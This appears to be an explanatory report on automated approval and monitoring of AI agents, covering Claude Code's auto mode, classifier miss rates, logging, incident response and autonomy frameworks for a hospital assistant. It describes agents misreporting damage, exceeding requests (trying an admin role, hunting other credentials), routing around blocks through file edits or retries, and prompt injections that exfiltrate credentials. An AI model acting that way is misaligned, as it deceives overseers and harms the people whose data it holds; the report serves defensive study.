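Anthropic describes up to four steps for each action the agent proposes:

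1. Fixed rules let safe actions through. Ordinary software allows anything that only reads or searches files, and any edit inside the user's project folder. It also follows rules the user has written, but ignores those so broad that they would let the agent run any code it likes.
2. A fast classifier looks at everything else, such as system commands and web requests. It is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
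3. If it does object, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it decides. The software blocks the action only if this slower check objects too.
4. The agent then receives the reason for the block, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions, and adds a warning if it finds any.

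A hospital could build the same steps into its assistant. Fixed rules would let it search the current patient's record and save a draft, and the classifier would check each reply before it went out. But the last step needs a person present. In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An assistant that answers messages overnight would need a nurse on call, or a rule that holds blocked messages until morning.

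### Why the classifier sees so little

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example with a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions.

Suppose a nurse asks for a summary of a letter, and hidden text in the letter makes the assistant try to email the patient's record to a stranger. The classifier receives the nurse's request and the proposed email, but not the letter. It can detect that the email doesn't match the request, and the hidden text can't mislead it.

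Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real cases of agents overstepping when the inputs included the agent's explanations and the tool results. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the agent may have found that number in a search or made it up. The same would apply to an appointment number when a nurse asks the assistant to cancel a duplicate booking. Anthropic has since had ordinary software supply a few of these facts. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier. A hospital's software could similarly look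 up the patient's name and appointment time.

### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

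The second check reviews only the actions the first has flagged. It can release them, which may reduce false alarms or add misses, but it can't catch anything the first check missed. On real traffic, it cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also released five or six of the 52 oversteps and 39 of the 1,000 data thefts.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the work. The fast check alone would mistakenly block eight or nine of every 100 actions it checked, and many users would probably turn it off. A hospital might accept that many false alarms for messages that mention a dose, but use both checks for appointment reminders.

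The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Two biases in the sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the fast check and to choose what the classifier sees.

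Retries could add to the risk. Pik (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, points out that a model may judge the same action differently the second time. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and judged each one independently, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through within three attempts. Real judgements of similar actions are probably not independent, but the risk from retries is still a good reason to return control to a person after a few blocks.

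### The August comparison with people

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the August experiment with paid testers. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they blocked only six that it let through.

People would probably have been little use as a second line of defence. Testers had blocked about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the model were apparently hard for people too. Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode blocked would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers might have done better if they had seen only the few requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful.

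Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from users who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

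Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Someone working on a live database may have stayed with manual approval because the work was dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes protected equally well.

The flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, people might run the same number of sessions in each mode, with ten in each doing serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions but 420 auto-mode sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, although auto mode had prevented nothing. These numbers are invented, as Anthropic didn't publish the real ones. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because it lets an agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to do harm. A trial would have to assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions,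 or in a random sample of them.

### The case for automated approval

Automated approval removes most of the interruptions that teach people to approve requests without reading them. OpenAI's Auto-review lets Codex work freely in an isolated environment and checks only the actions that reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the isolated environment. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

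This could save a hospital a lot of staff time. If it received 14,000 messages a day, each leading to one checked action, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean 56 mistaken blocks. At 33 seconds each, the median with the consequence screen, a nurse could review those in half an hour, while reviewing all 14,000 replies would take 16 shifts.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the agent and the reviewer separate. Developers train an agent to finish tasks, which may lead it to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. The developer can also test and improve the reviewer separately. At Anthropic, for example, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier stopped the action because it went far beyond the request.

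How much a hospital gains from auto mode depends on how it reviews actions now. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### When consent is unclear

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent would force-push, overwriting the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

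Vague requests can make the miss rate much worse. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the fixed rules allow without a check. Agents that couldn't use the expected command often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of oversteps and blocked 31.9% of harmless actions. Ji and colleagues chose the tasks to be ambiguous, so they don't think the result contradicts Anthropic's 17%.

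A hospital could create the same gap by letting the assistant edit drafts freely while another program sends everything in the drafts folder at six o'clock. The assistant could then send a message without a check by editing a draft.

Anthropic's current rules require more precise consent to lift a block. The user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The classifier also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who need a firm guarantee. According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, though a question would often be the best remedy for a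 vague request.

Even clear consent offers no protection if someone has deceived the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would find no mismatch here, since the user made the request. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that auto mode should refuse even if the user asks. A model still has to recognise these actions, whereas software that blocks unknown destinations and keeps credentials out of reach works regardless of anyone's intent.

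### Blind spots that models share

In the March design, one Anthropic model checked the work of others. Models from the same developer may have learned the same misconceptions, so a reviewer could approve a mistake for the same reason that the agent made it. How often models share such errors is unclear. Pik, whose company sells additional controls for coding agents, also worries that a clever planted instruction might produce an action that looks exactly like what the user wanted.

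Using a reviewer from another developer would not help if it lacked the same information. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a third developer, as the agent. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The command looked harmless, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

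Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, using the same OpenAI model. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it changes, and gives the model a short report. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. This cut the rate of harm from 62.7% to 6.9% in those tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% in a broader set of 682 tasks.

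Showing the reviewer a command's effects worked better than making it stricter. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without the report of effects, Caper's reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%.

A hospital could use trial runs for changes to its own records. Before the assistant closes "resolved" conversations, software could work out which ones would close and report, for example, that twelve end with a patient's question. A trial run can't take back a message that has reached someone, so it has to stop before sending any. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for instance with a tool that does nothing harmful until the trial is over.

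Willison gives an example that would be hard to catch with either method. A software package's documentation tells the agent to download files with a second program before running the package's tests, and that program steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Who ran the tests

Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that sell the systems:

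| Test | Who ran it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real oversteps, auto mode | Anthropic | 17% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers, auto mode | A research company hired by Anthropic | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, auto mode | Apollo Research with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Synthetic oversteps, Auto-review | OpenAI | 9.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% |

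The test with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, included attacks that Anthropic never saw. After the changes, auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had worked on. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs' test, in which no planted instruction succeeded.

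Vendors can also choose which cases to count. OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included other categories, such as deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. They also report that people and programs testing the reviewer misled it into approving commands.

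The results of the two academic tests look much worse for auto mode, but their tasks were chosen to be hard, and Wu and colleagues did not use Anthropic's classifier. These tests show where such a check fails, while the vendors' tests better indicate how often it fails in ordinary programming. A hospital has no evidence of either kind about how such a check would perform in its own work.

### From code to patients and payments

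Programming suits automated approval in ways that medicine does not. Many dangerous commands look dangerous, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In medicine, a reply with a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg looks just like a correct one. The classifier would need the medication list to detect the error, but auto mode withholds tool results from the classifier to protect it from planted text. The hospital could have ordinary software compare the dose with the prescription and give the classifier only the result.

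Payments raise the same difficulty. If a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay this month's invoices and one of them is forged, the payment still matches the request. The classifier has no basis for blocking it unless software also checks the account number against a list of approved suppliers.

A hospital assistant's user may also be someone whose request shouldn't be enough to authorise an action. Auto mode treats the user's words as authority, which makes sense when the user is an engineer working on her own project. When patients write to the assistant directly, their messages are both requests and untrusted text. A thief using a patient's account could ask for the whole record, and the classifier would count the action as matching the request. The reviewer therefore has to check requests against the hospital's rules about what a patient may ask for.

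Anthropic has nevertheless extended automated approval beyond programming. In October 2026 it announced that an automated check would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, although the August figures apply only to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for its browser agent, advises users to watch closely and review the work when it involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The agent is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete anything in any mode. Claude Code defaults to manual approval where an organisation has applied Anthropic's HIPAA configuration.

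Anthropic advises that people personally review high-stakes changes to live production systems, even though its testers blocked few dangerous commands. The advice can still make sense because an engineer who changes a live database a few times a month knows the system and has a reason to look closely. Auto mode could make her reviews more careful by removing the routine requests, though Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

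## What should be tested before launch and monitored afterwards?

Most published miss rates and attack success rates come from programming or office work. A hospital that wants to know how often its assistant leaks a record or cancels the wrong appointment has to measure this itself, first in a test system and then after launch.

### A test plan

The plan should begin with a list of the harms that matter. For the hospital assistant, the list might be:

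- A message to one patient contains another patient's data.
- Data from a record goes to an address outside the hospital.
- The assistant changes or cancels something that nobody asked it to change.
- A reply gives dangerous advice about a drug.
- An urgent message never reaches a nurse.

After each test run, the hospital should check the mailbox, the calendar and the records for these harms, because the assistant's own report is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of harm caused by agents. In the cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents continued as if nothing had gone wrong and another 11% made false claims. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

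The hospital should test the whole product, because restrictions that work separately can leave gaps between them. In 77 of the 290 reports, a restriction on an agent's built-in tools did not cover its shell, which lets it run operating system commands. An agent that wasn't allowed to open a file with its reading tool could still print it with a shell command. Tests should also include long sessions, because in 28 reports the agent lost an instruction when the software shortened a long conversation.

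Tests should use the same permissions as the live product, with invented patient records. A test account with less access than the live one would hide the most serious configuration mistakes, and real records would expose patients to the leaks the test is meant to find. The invented data should include difficult cases, such as two patients with the same name, a couple who share a login and a letter filed under the wrong person. All outgoing messages should go to a test mailbox.

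Adaptive attacks beat defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list, so testers should know how the product works, see the result of each attempt and have time to try again. Some should attack as patients with an account, some as outsiders who can only get a letter into the record, and some as curious employees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt and varying an agent's tools and degree of autonomy to reveal the full range of its behaviour. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, so they may behave differently in use.

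An assistant that refused every request would pass most of these security tests, so the plan also needs a few hundred ordinary requests to measure how many the assistant completes correctly. It can also test whether the assistant notices and undoes damage it has caused. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Using the team's file system, which shows agents the effects of each command, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, they assumed the change was part of the task, but the user could still reject the change.

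The results apply only to the version the hospital tested. A new model may follow planted instructions that the old one rejected, a new tool may open a way to send data out, and a new data source may bring in text from outsiders. After any such change, the hospital should rerun its tests, including every attack that has ever worked, and after a large change it should also bring back the human attackers. Its contract should require the supplier to announce model updates, because the supplier can replace the model without the hospital changing anything.

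Even a good test can't show that harm is very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, the hospital would need about 30,000 independent actions with no harmful ones. A busy hospital's assistant would carry out that many within days, but someone would have to check them all. The joint guidance recommends a phased launch, in which an organisation gives the system little access and autonomy at first, then uses continuing evaluation to decide whether to extend or withdraw them.

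### What to record for each action

If something goes wrong after launch, investigators need to know what the assistant did and on whose behalf. Suppose it sends a patient an appointment letter at a nurse's request. The log entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Requester | Nurse 212, logged in on the ward |
| Authority used | Nurse 212's access rights, for request 88140 |
| Data read | Appointment 5519; contact record 4417, version 12 |
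| Tool called | Send letter, with template 3 |
| Destination | Portal account of patient 4417 |
| Approval | Nurse 212, at 10.42 |
| Result | Delivered at 10.43 |

The first two fields matter because if a log names only the assistant, every misuse of its privileges looks legitimate. The log should have separate fields for the data the assistant read and the destination, since the assistant may open 20 records and send only one. Each entry should also record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, so that investigators can try to reproduce the action.

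The program that carries out tool calls should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise requiring human approval for any request to delete logs. They also recommend reviewing high-risk incidents first, including cases where a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action. The log therefore has to include actions that were not carried out.

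A log of full prompts and replies would be a second medical record, so it should list each record's number and version instead of its text. For each outgoing file, the log can store a fingerprint instead of the file itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file with a secret key, and investigators who find a suspicious file can use it to check whether the assistant sent that file.

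Investigators sometimes need the full text of prompts, for instance to find a planted instruction. The hospital can keep it in a separate store for a short time, let only a few named people open it, and record each time someone does. The ordinary log also needs protection. If an entry shows that the assistant searched the HIV clinic's files for patient 4417, anyone who can look up that number learns something about the patient's health.

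### Forty-four false alarms for every real one

The hospital will also want software that monitors these actions and flags any that look harmful. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those. Suppose also that its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' work for auto mode's two checks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
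|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | About 4,000 | About 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.4%, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 18%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

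At 14,000 patient messages a day and one action per message, the hospital would reach a million actions in about 71 days and get 57 alarms a day. To find out whether an action broke a rule, a nurse may have to read the request, the record and the earlier steps. Assuming that takes ten minutes, reviewing the alarms would take nine and a half hours a day. If each message led to five actions, the hospital would need six people working eight-hour shifts each day to review the alarms.

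The reviewers would also get used to false alarms. If they recognised only half of the real alarms, the hospital would catch 45 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 90. The hospital can help reviewers by showing them the most worrying alarms first, such as those where data from several patients is going to a new address.

A reviewer who sees an alarm only after a message has gone out can limit the harm but can't prevent it. The software should therefore hold flagged actions that nobody could undo, and let reversible ones run and queue them for review. For each harmful action it holds, it will also delay about 44 harmless ones. That is acceptable if it prevents a leaked record and the delayed messages are appointment reminders, but not if a patient with chest pain is waiting for a reply. When the software holds an urgent reply, it must therefore pass the patient's message to a nurse immediately.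 The hospital also has to decide who reviews held actions at night.

Stopping the whole assistant at every alarm would interrupt it 57 times a day. The hospital needs a more certain signal for that.

### Planted records and credentials

Dragos used canary tokens to find out whether AI providers were leaking prompts. A hospital can plant the same kind of bait in its own systems, such as a record for an invented patient, a fake password in a settings file, or a made-up doctor in the address book. Almost any use of this bait deserves an immediate response.

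Fake records and passwords planted as bait can reveal mistakes as well as attacks. If a search for one patient returns the invented patient's record, the permission filter has probably failed. One of Anthropic's agents searched for other credentials after a failed login. If the hospital's assistant did the same and tried the fake password, the hospital would find out even if the assistant never mentioned it.

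Some ordinary programs will also access the bait. The indexing program reads all records, backups copy them, and security scanners may open any link they find. The hospital has to exempt each of these programs by name, and only for its normal task. It also has to keep the invented patient out of bills, statistics and waiting lists. Each planted password should be different, as in Dragos's experiment.

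Planted records can't replace the monitor, because they detect only people who access them. A thief who steals one real patient's record would probably never access a planted one.

### Responding to an alarm

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, the assistant tries to send the invented patient's record to an outside address. The response has six steps:

1. Stop the agent. The program that carries out tool calls should refuse all further calls, including any scheduled messages, because a hijacked model may ignore an instruction to stop. Patients' messages go to the nurse on call.
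2. Revoke credentials. The hospital cancels the assistant's keys, ends its open sessions and blocks any user account that the attacker may control.
3. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, the model's context, its memory and the document that seems to have caused the problem. They switch off automatic deletion and ask suppliers to do the same. This has to happen before anyone repairs anything, since a repair can destroy the traces.
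4. Reverse the changes. Staff restore altered records and appointments from earlier versions. They also remove the planted text from the record, the search index and the memory, or the assistant may read it again after the restart.
5. Establish whose data was affected. The log shows which records the assistant read and where it sent anything. The search has to go back to the first suspicious action, which may be weeks before the alarm. If the log doesn't show which of the records left the hospital, the hospital should assume that all of them did.
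6. Notify regulators and patients within the legal deadlines.

In 40% of Zhong and colleagues' cases with a known outcome, at least part of the damage was permanent. Users recovered easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%.

The hospital may have to report a breach before it understands what happened. The GDPR lets it give the regulator the facts in stages, so it can meet the 72-hour limit with an incomplete account. If the risk to patients is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. Under HIPAA, the 60-day period starts when the hospital knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so an alarm that nobody reads could start it. The hospital should look up the right contacts in advance so that it doesn't write to a general mailbox, the mistake OpenAI made after the Medicare portal breach.

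The joint guidance recommends testing the response procedure before an incident. A rehearsal at night would show whether anyone on duty knows how to stop the assistant and is allowed to.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's AI tools while stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea has denied it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Most of what is known comes from a report that Binance published on 3 November. The company described it as a first report, promised an independent review, and withheld some technical details that could help other attackers (Anadolu Ajansı, *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*).

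Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's account:

- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advert and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
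- In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer about a job. During an interview, he downloaded a coding exercise onto his work computer. It contained malware that his security software didn't detect.
- On 20 October, the attacker used the second engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software.
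- On 29 October, the attacker logged in to the third engineer's computer and used the first engineer's stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Within four minutes, five wallets sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attacker.

The AI tool's known role is therefore limited. According to the timeline in Constantin's article, the tool helped the hackers reach two developers' systems, but they carried out the theft with stolen credentials and a script, even though the article opens by stating that they used the tool to take control of the wallets.

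Neither Muncaster nor Constantin reports what the tool was, what it had access to or how the attacker misused it. The tool may have had an account that could control many employees' computers, in which case narrower permissions would help. Or it may have passed on a malicious file that colleagues trusted, in which case checks on what it distributes would help. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with a permissions problem, but a company might do the same with any compromised system.

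It is also unclear whether Binance missed a warning. The only warning in these accounts is the June infection, which the company noticed and acted on. Neither account mentions staff ignoring an alarm in the nine days between the attacker's use of the AI tool and the theft. The monitoring may have detected nothing, or it may have raised an alarm that Binance has not made public. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that three security firms will review the company's procedures.

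Some lessons don't depend on the missing details. Changing the first engineer's credentials in June took away the attackers' access but not their knowledge of who worked on the wallets, so after such an incident an organisation should also monitor the victim's colleagues more closely. No review team could have investigated an alarm in the four minutes it took to move the XRP, so only an automatic hold or a cap on transfers could have worked in time.

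Early findings can also be incomplete. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentioned one engineer's laptop as the suspected entry point. Four days later, the company described three engineers' computers and the AI tool.

Other claims about the theft are commentary. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new and that no other step required a model. This is consistent with Binance's timeline. He also calls the permission to deploy software "over-broad", which is his own judgement.

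Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected his computer may keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal that he was looking for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. He advises promising in advance that nobody will be punished for such a report. A hospital could make the same promise to a nurse who has approved a message she shouldn't have, since she may know about the mistake long before any monitoring detects it.

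## How should an organisation decide what a model may do without approval?

A hospital that has tested its assistant and can monitor it still has to decide, for each action, whether a person must approve it. Asking about every action works badly, because people who face many requests approve most of the dangerous ones. If the assistant never asks, the hospital depends entirely on its software limits and alarms.

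### Five properties of an action

The harm a wrong action can do depends on how sensitive the data is, how many patients are affected, how badly each is affected, and whether anyone can undo the action. Nobody can undo a disclosure, for example. Data can be sensitive without looking medical, like a list of appointments at an HIV clinic.

An assistant is more likely to take a wrong action after it has read untrusted content, so the risk can change during a session. If it sends an appointment letter before reading anything from outside, no planted instruction can have influenced it. The same tool call is riskier after the assistant has read a forwarded letter, which could contain such an instruction.

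It also matters whether the action sends data out or changes a record. An assistant that only reads and drafts can still mislead a nurse, but she has a chance to notice the mistake before she acts on it.

| Action | Data involved | Can staff undo it? | Plausible worst result | Untrusted text in context | Sends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a patient the opening hours | None | They can send a correction | A wasted journey | Patient's message | Sends |
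| Move an appointment | Appointment details | Until someone takes the old slot | Late treatment for one patient | Patient's message | Changes |
| Summarise a record for a nurse | Whole record | Until she relies on it | She overlooks an urgent symptom | Messages and outside letters | Neither |
| Send a test result | Lab result | No | A stranger learns a diagnosis | Patient's message | Sends |
| Change a dose in the medication list | Prescription | Until someone takes the wrong dose | Death | Messages and outside letters | Changes |

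A hospital should require approval or set a strict limit in software for any action that rates very badly on even one of these properties. It shouldn't average them into a single score. Changing a dose sends no data outside the hospital and affects only one patient, so an average could make it look only moderately risky.

### Why one level for the whole product is too coarse

If a hospital sets a single level of autonomy for the whole assistant, a level strict enough for the most dangerous action requires nurses to approve messages about opening hours, while a level suited to the typical action lets the assistant change doses without approval.

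Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, avoided this choice when it gave its own IT help desk to an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes what the company did. It scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

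- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it. A reviewer later audits a sample.
- For about 30%, such as finding out why a connection between two systems has failed, the agent investigates and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software.

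The method depends on judging correctly which actions can be reversed. Dayos puts requests for access in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access, but by then someone may have read the files. A hospital that mistakenly gave a clerk access to psychiatric notes could do lasting harm before the next audit.

A type of action can also be too broad a category for a single rule. Cancelling an appointment carries little risk when the patient has logged in, asked for it and confirmed the date, but more when the assistant has only inferred that the booking is a duplicate. The hospital can set different rules for these cases, because ordinary software can check whether the patient confirmed.

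Rules for single actions can still allow harm from a combination of actions, such as a permitted search followed by a permitted message. The hospital therefore also needs a rule for the whole session.

### How the Rule of Two limits a session

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes such a rule for prompt injection. Until models can reliably detect and refuse these attacks, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

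- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must at least work under supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check.

Changing state means altering anything outside the model, such as an appointment. The Rule of Two is therefore stricter than Willison's three conditions for data theft, which cover only ways of sending data out. An assistant that can read patients' messages and records and edit medication lists, but can't send anything, would pass Willison's test but break the rule. To comply, the hospital could remove the editing tool or have a clinician approve each edit.

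Meta also lets an agent exchange one property for another during a session, provided that no attack can get from untrusted text through private data to an outside effect. For example, the assistant could look up a rare drug on the web and then open the patient's record. Before opening the record, it would have to lose its web and messaging tools for the rest of the session, because the web page may have contained a planted instruction.

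The rule is harder to apply to replies. Meta accepts an email agent that reads everything if it can write only to trusted recipients. An assistant that replies only to the patient's own portal account seems to qualify, but the patient also wrote the untrusted text, and if a thief has taken over the account, the replies go to the thief. The rule also does not specify which checks count as reliable, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

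Meta doesn't claim that its Rule of Two covers agents' own mistakes, or what it calls "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a reply. In a hospital, misinformation may be the worst outcome, and an assistant that satisfies the rule can still spread it. An organisation can therefore use the rule to identify designs that need supervision, but not to establish that a design is safe without it.

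### Where Singapore's framework puts checkpoints

IMDA's framework covers accidents as well as attacks. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The framework separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides what to do. Two hospital assistants might have the same rescheduling tools, but one follows a fixed procedure while the other plans its own steps. The second is less predictable, even if both need approval for the same actions.

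IMDA divides the sources of risk into those that make a failure worse and those that make it more likely. A failure is worse if the field tolerates few errors, the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, or its actions are hard to reverse. It is more likely if the task is complex, the agent plans freely, outsiders can reach it, several agents interact, or a supplier runs the agent and the customer can't inspect it. An assistant that moves appointments by a fixed procedure has few of these risk factors, while one that reads a cardiologist's letter and decides what to do next has nearly all of them.

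The framework recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or sending a communication
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted

If a hospital took the second item literally, a nurse would have to approve every reply, even one that only gives the opening hours. IMDA also says that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, but it gives no threshold for which messages need approval, so the hospital has to set its own. For example, it could require approval for any reply that mentions a symptom, a drug or a test result.

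The item on unusual behaviour is easier to apply, because software can detect much of it. An assistant that opens five records to answer one message should probably have to stop. IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action by default when no approver is available or no policy covers it.

The organisation has to judge whether the risk that remains after these measures is tolerable. The framework includes no numerical threshold, and one that suits a bank would probably not suit a hospital.

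### Who should give the approval?

A framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes autonomy by what the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels:

| Level | User's role | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A nurse works through the inbox and asks the assistant to find a result or shorten a paragraph |
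| 2 | Collaborator | The nurse and the assistant share the inbox, and she can edit its work or take over any message |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads the work and asks for her advice, and she can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks her only when it is stuck or before a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant works alone, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

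Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weaker one work alone on a simple task. A hospital therefore does not need to give its assistant more freedom just because the supplier has released a better model.

They consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The hospital assistant could work at level 4 when it moves appointments and at level 1 when a pharmacist uses it to check a prescription.

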